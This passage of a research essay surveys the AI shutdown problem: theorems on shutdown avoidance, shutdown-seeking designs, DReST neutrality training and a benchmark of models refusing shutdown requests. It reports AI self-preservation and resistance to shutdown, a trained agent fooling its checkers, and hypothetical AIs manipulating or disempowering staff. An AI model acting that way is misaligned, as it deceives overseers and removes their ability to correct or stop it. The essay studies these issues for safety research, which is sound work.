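Goldstein and Robinson also describe an experiment with a faulty reward, which shows how hard it is to identify a goal from behavior. Programmers trained an AI to pick up a simulated ball, but it learned to hover its hand in front of the ball, which fooled the people checking its work into thinking it had grasped the ball. They say the AI had acquired the goal of making people believe it had picked up the ball. But an AI that had only learned to repeat a successful position would have behaved the same way. Changing the checkers' viewpoint could separate the two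 explanations, since only an AI trying to fool them would have a reason to move its hand to suit the new view.

The accounts of the wolves that ran into a rock and the agent that left its room don't include a comparable test. They describe only what the agents did in the settings where they were trained, and that behavior could come from a habit as easily as from a goal.

A theoretical argument suggests that most goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar consider a new state in which one action shuts the agent down and others lead to states that it can keep returning to. They treat every goal that fits the agent's training as equally likely. If the agent discounts later rewards only slightly, any goal that favors shutdown becomes one that doesn't when the reward for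 the shutdown state is swapped with the reward for one of the other states. With n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. For four states, that is at least four goals out of five.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to treating all these goals as equally likely. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. Training is therefore some evidence of how a model will behave in new situations. This objection is particularly relevant to an agent trained with step penalties. In the theorem, shutdown lies outside the agent's training, whereas the corridor robot may have ended half a million episodes. If it has learned to treat a switch-off as another episode ending, goals that favor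 shutdown are more likely than the count implies.

### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues describe an idealized agent that seeks certain death when every reward is negative. They suggest using this tendency as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI when it becomes too capable. Other tripwire proposals require designers to specify a condition that the AI must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might find a way around it. An agent with only negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, rather than improve itself until it became superintelligent.

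Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative. They warn that a death-seeking agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. They also caution that real agents may behave differently from their idealized ones.

The agent may also stop at the wrong time, because it stops when it becomes able to end itself, which may be well before or after it becomes dangerous. If a single command is enough, it will stop before it has done any work, but if it has to break into a guarded data center, it won't stop until it is capable of doing so. The designers still have to choose an obstacle of the right difficulty, even if they don't have to write down a condition for stopping.

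### An AI whose only goal is shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs whose only final goal is shutdown, with barriers to shutdown that come down when the AI completes tasks for people. The choice of barrier is central to their proposal. For example, designers who worry about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code. An AI that can't break the code has to earn access by doing its work. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down rather than use the skill against people. To guard against an AI going online, designers could put the shutdown procedure on a website. To guard against a robot leaving its room, they could put the button next door.

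Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for this design, including that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Designers would struggle to define human flourishing precisely, but they could define shutdown as the AI's computing use falling below some threshold. They could then train the AI by giving it a large reward whenever it pressed a shutdown button. The same goal would suit many different jobs, because each user could control access to a shutdown command.

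Another claimed benefit is that the AI would have less reason to take extreme measures. Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips, and it can never be certain that it has succeeded. Even after making a million, when it is 99.999% sure, it can become slightly surer by making more or checking again. It may therefore keep using resources until it comes into conflict with people. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. An AI that has shut down can't entrench, because it can't do anything. It also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it would have to be running to believe anything.

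The AI could still take extreme measures before shutting down. If it expected people to block any second attempt to shut down, it might try to disempower them before its first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to disempower people is less reliable than trying to shut down, and that people who noticed the danger could let the AI shut down immediately. They add that an AI that sought temporary shutdown might set up defenses so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. They expect an AI that sought permanent shutdown to have less incentive to entrench itself, but it might still want to prevent people from switching it back on.

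The third claimed benefit is a tripwire that works after release, without anyone having to monitor the AI directly. Designers choose which dangerous ability will trigger it by building a barrier that the AI needs that ability to get past. This gives them more control over timing than negative rewards alone, but they have to anticipate which dangerous ability will emerge first. For example, if the barrier is a safe that the AI must hack to open, an AI that learned to deceive people before it learned to hack would not trigger the tripwire when it became deceptive.

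Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI trained with a button may come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, just as the corridor robot may come to seek ledges. It would then have an incentive to disable the button's shutdown function so it could press the button and keep running. They suggest that systematically negative rewards, which Martin and colleagues studied, might be a better way to give the AI the goal of shutting down. But negative rewards would give the AI no reason to prefer shutdown if it could stop the penalties while continuing to run.

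### Objections and replies

According to Goldstein and Robinson, Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an AI seeking shutdown will manipulate people into shutting it down. The AI could then be unsafe if the manipulation is harmful, or useless if people keep shutting it down.

Suppose an AI receives a reward of 100 when it shuts down, with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. If it does its assigned task, it has a 95% chance of reaching shutdown after 20 hours, for an expected return of about 78. It gets a higher return, 99, if it alarms the staff and they switch it off after one hour.

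Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to misbehavior with a slow shutdown, in which people first reduce the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up its own shutdown. In the example, a delay of more than about 24 hours would make the task the better choice for the AI. The delay helps only because the AI discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the AI would compare only how likely each option was to lead to eventual shutdown, and it would still alarm the staff if that was more likely to do so.

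They also argue that such failures would be safe enough to learn from. If an AI that was supposed to draw cute animals produced disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its designers could change the barriers and try again. They think manipulation would be a decisive objection only if nobody could design effective barriers, and they accept that this might be true for superintelligent systems. Learning from failure also requires that the first attempt at manipulation does little damage, which is harder to rely on as systems become more capable.

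An AI might destroy other things along with itself. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI with access to a bomb might kill many people while destroying itself. They also consider an AI that regards all its copies and all similar systems as itself, and so might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none survived. They respond that designers must prevent the AI from forming such ideas, but they don't explain how. It is also unclear what shutdown means for a language model that runs as many separate copies, since stopping one leaves the others running.

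The AI might also build other AIs to help it earn its shutdown, and those AIs might not seek shutdown themselves. Goldstein and Robinson reply that it would face the same risks as human designers, because its creations could learn the wrong goal or behave unpredictably. It would therefore have a reason to make them safe, perhaps by giving them the goal of shutdown. This reply is strongest when an unsafe helper could delay the AI's own shutdown. An AI whose only goal is shutdown would have no reason to prevent trouble that a helper would cause only afterwards.

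Selection could work against these systems too, because those that shut themselves down in ordinary use would not remain available for people to copy and improve. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid a safety measure that makes their products less useful. Goldstein and Robinson call this loss of usefulness a safety tax. They suggest avoiding it by using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then giving the deployed systems other goals. They acknowledge that the deployed systems would then have no tripwire.

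A very capable AI might pass every barrier immediately and do no work. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would show designers their barriers were too weak, and that the designers should be relieved the AI wanted only shutdown. This is a good defense of the design as a safety test, but it is less useful to anyone who needs the AI to do a job.

The proposal leaves other risks. Goldstein and Robinson note that a dangerous AI could behave like a safe one during testing, and that an AI able to change its own goals could lose its goal of shutting down. An AI that kept the goal might resist attempts to remove it, because without that goal the AI would be less likely to shut down.

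### Why indifference is a knife edge

Soares and colleagues proposed a different solution. Their AI would pursue ordinary goals until someone pressed a shutdown button, and would then pursue shutdown. The designers would balance the two aims so exactly that the AI never gained by encouraging or preventing a press. Goldstein and Robinson think this balance would be much harder to achieve than a simple goal of shutdown.

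The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 that helps explain the difficulty. In Thorstad's presentation, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 20% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to press the button itself. If shutdown has a value of 8, the agent's expected values depend on how much it values continuing to run:

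| Value of continuing | Leave the button alone | Try to prevent a press | Try to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

In the top row, the agent does best by preventing the button from being pressed, and in the bottom row, by pressing it. The middle row is the only one where it has no reason to influence the button, because shutdown and continuing have exactly the same value there.

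Thornley's theorem reaches this conclusion without assigning numbers to outcomes. It uses six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It likes a higher chance of a better outcome.
- Shifting probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
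- It predicts its own later choices and uses them to decide what to do now.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) discusses two theorems, one of his own and one by Soares and colleagues, which suggest that agents will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down. Under the theorems' conditions, if an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, any improvement to either run, however small, makes the agent prefer that run. Thornley calls this a knife edge. The corridor robot with no goal reward is in the same position, since even a tiny step penalty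 makes falling the better choice.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it shows dangerous AIs will resist shutdown. A request to shut down is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues. In the table, the request might reduce the value of continuing from 10 to 7. The agent would then try to press the button, as the theorem predicts. He also points out that an agent that respects people's wishes may object to interfering with the button after such a request. It would then violate the last of the six conditions, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

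Thornley argues that designers may fail to train either an agent that always does what people want or one that is reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thorstad replies that an imperfect agent could still care enough to stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe. The theorem can't settle this disagreement because it takes the agent's preferences as given and doesn't show which ones training will produce.

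### No preference between different lengths

Thornley proposes avoiding the knife edge by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, even when one becomes much better or worse. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a run up to shutdown. An agent that likes money would prefer earning $100 in one hour to earning $50 in one hour, but would have no preference between earning $50 in one hour and earning $100 in two.

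This differs from ranking the two trajectories equally. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. No set of numerical scores can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint. Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

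A step penalty wouldn't give such an agent termination bias, because the penalty cancels out between trajectories of the same length. But the agent also wouldn't hurry. If the corridor robot could only fall in two steps or reach the goal in ten, an ideal agent would choose each length half the time and so fall in half its episodes.

The training method is called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories). The agent faces the same choice many times and receives less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Since it can't see or remember its earlier choices, it does best to choose lengths at random. Thornley et al. used the method to train simple agents in grid worlds in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). The agents learned to vary their trajectory lengths while pursuing their goals effectively within each length.

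*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural-network agents and language models. In one of its prompts, a model can shut down after 50,000 timesteps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 with one that scores 9 or 7. An ordinary reward proportional to the score favors the longer run. DReST divides each score by the best score available at that length, so the stronger analysis earns the same reward at either length before the discount for repetition. The model is supposed to choose at random between the two stronger analyses and avoid the weaker ones.

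The grid-world agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. In grids they hadn't seen, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality, a measure of how randomly they chose between run lengths. DReST agents scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. An even split between two lengths would score 1, and a split of roughly 79% to 21% would score 0.75. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% on average compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents had done better in the training grids.

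Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the answer options had affected some of their language-model results. They repeated the experiments with larger models and randomized the order. The October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality after DReST training, and at most 0.23 before it. The models still chose the stronger piece of work almost every time.

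A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence their shutdown. One prompt describes a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a later one with a score of 9. By spending time on a script, the model could reduce the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its scores would fall to 1 and 7. Its expected score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5 because it would probably run for longer. An agent that satisfies Thornley's conditions should refuse, since it would score lower whether shutdown came early or late. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST reduced the share of answers that chose such a trade by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when the gain from the trade was small.

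This is useful evidence about generalization, because the models had trained only on choices with guaranteed outcomes and were tested on choices involving chance. But the models answered written questions about imagined shutdowns, so the results don't show how they would act if they could prevent a real one. The experiment also trained for neutrality rather than early termination. A similar test could compare two copies of a model, one trained with a penalty for every timestep and one without. If the penalized copy more often gave something up for an earlier shutdown in unfamiliar tasks, this would be evidence that it had learned more than a habit of giving short answers.

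Thorstad argues that a neutral agent gives up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 100. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score in these experiments, because the score compares its performance only with the best possible at the length it chose.

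Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected total score would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They reject it as a target because maximizing it would require an agent to prefer longer runs, and that agent might then resist shutdown. They hope that DReST agents will still be useful in tasks where the agent can't affect the length of the run, and in realistic settings where chance partly determines it. Thornley argues that a DReST agent would behave as if it were certain that it couldn't change its chance of shutdown, and would do its work as well as possible. It remains to be shown how much usefulness this would preserve in real work, where getting more done often requires running for longer.

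### How current models respond to shutdown

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding tasks and gave seven current models a tool to check whether each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model on one set, at 11.7%, and its rate on the same set was 47.5% in a separate run without the checking tool. When the models' output included reasons for continuing, these were often that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that the task was nearly finished.

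These tests measure whether a model stops when asked, which is different from seeking shutdown. A model could comply because it follows instructions or because it wants to stop. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorized shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, but it may have treated the hidden text as an instruction. The experiments also didn't compare copies of a model trained with and without step or length penalties, so they can't show whether such penalties make a model more willing to shut down.
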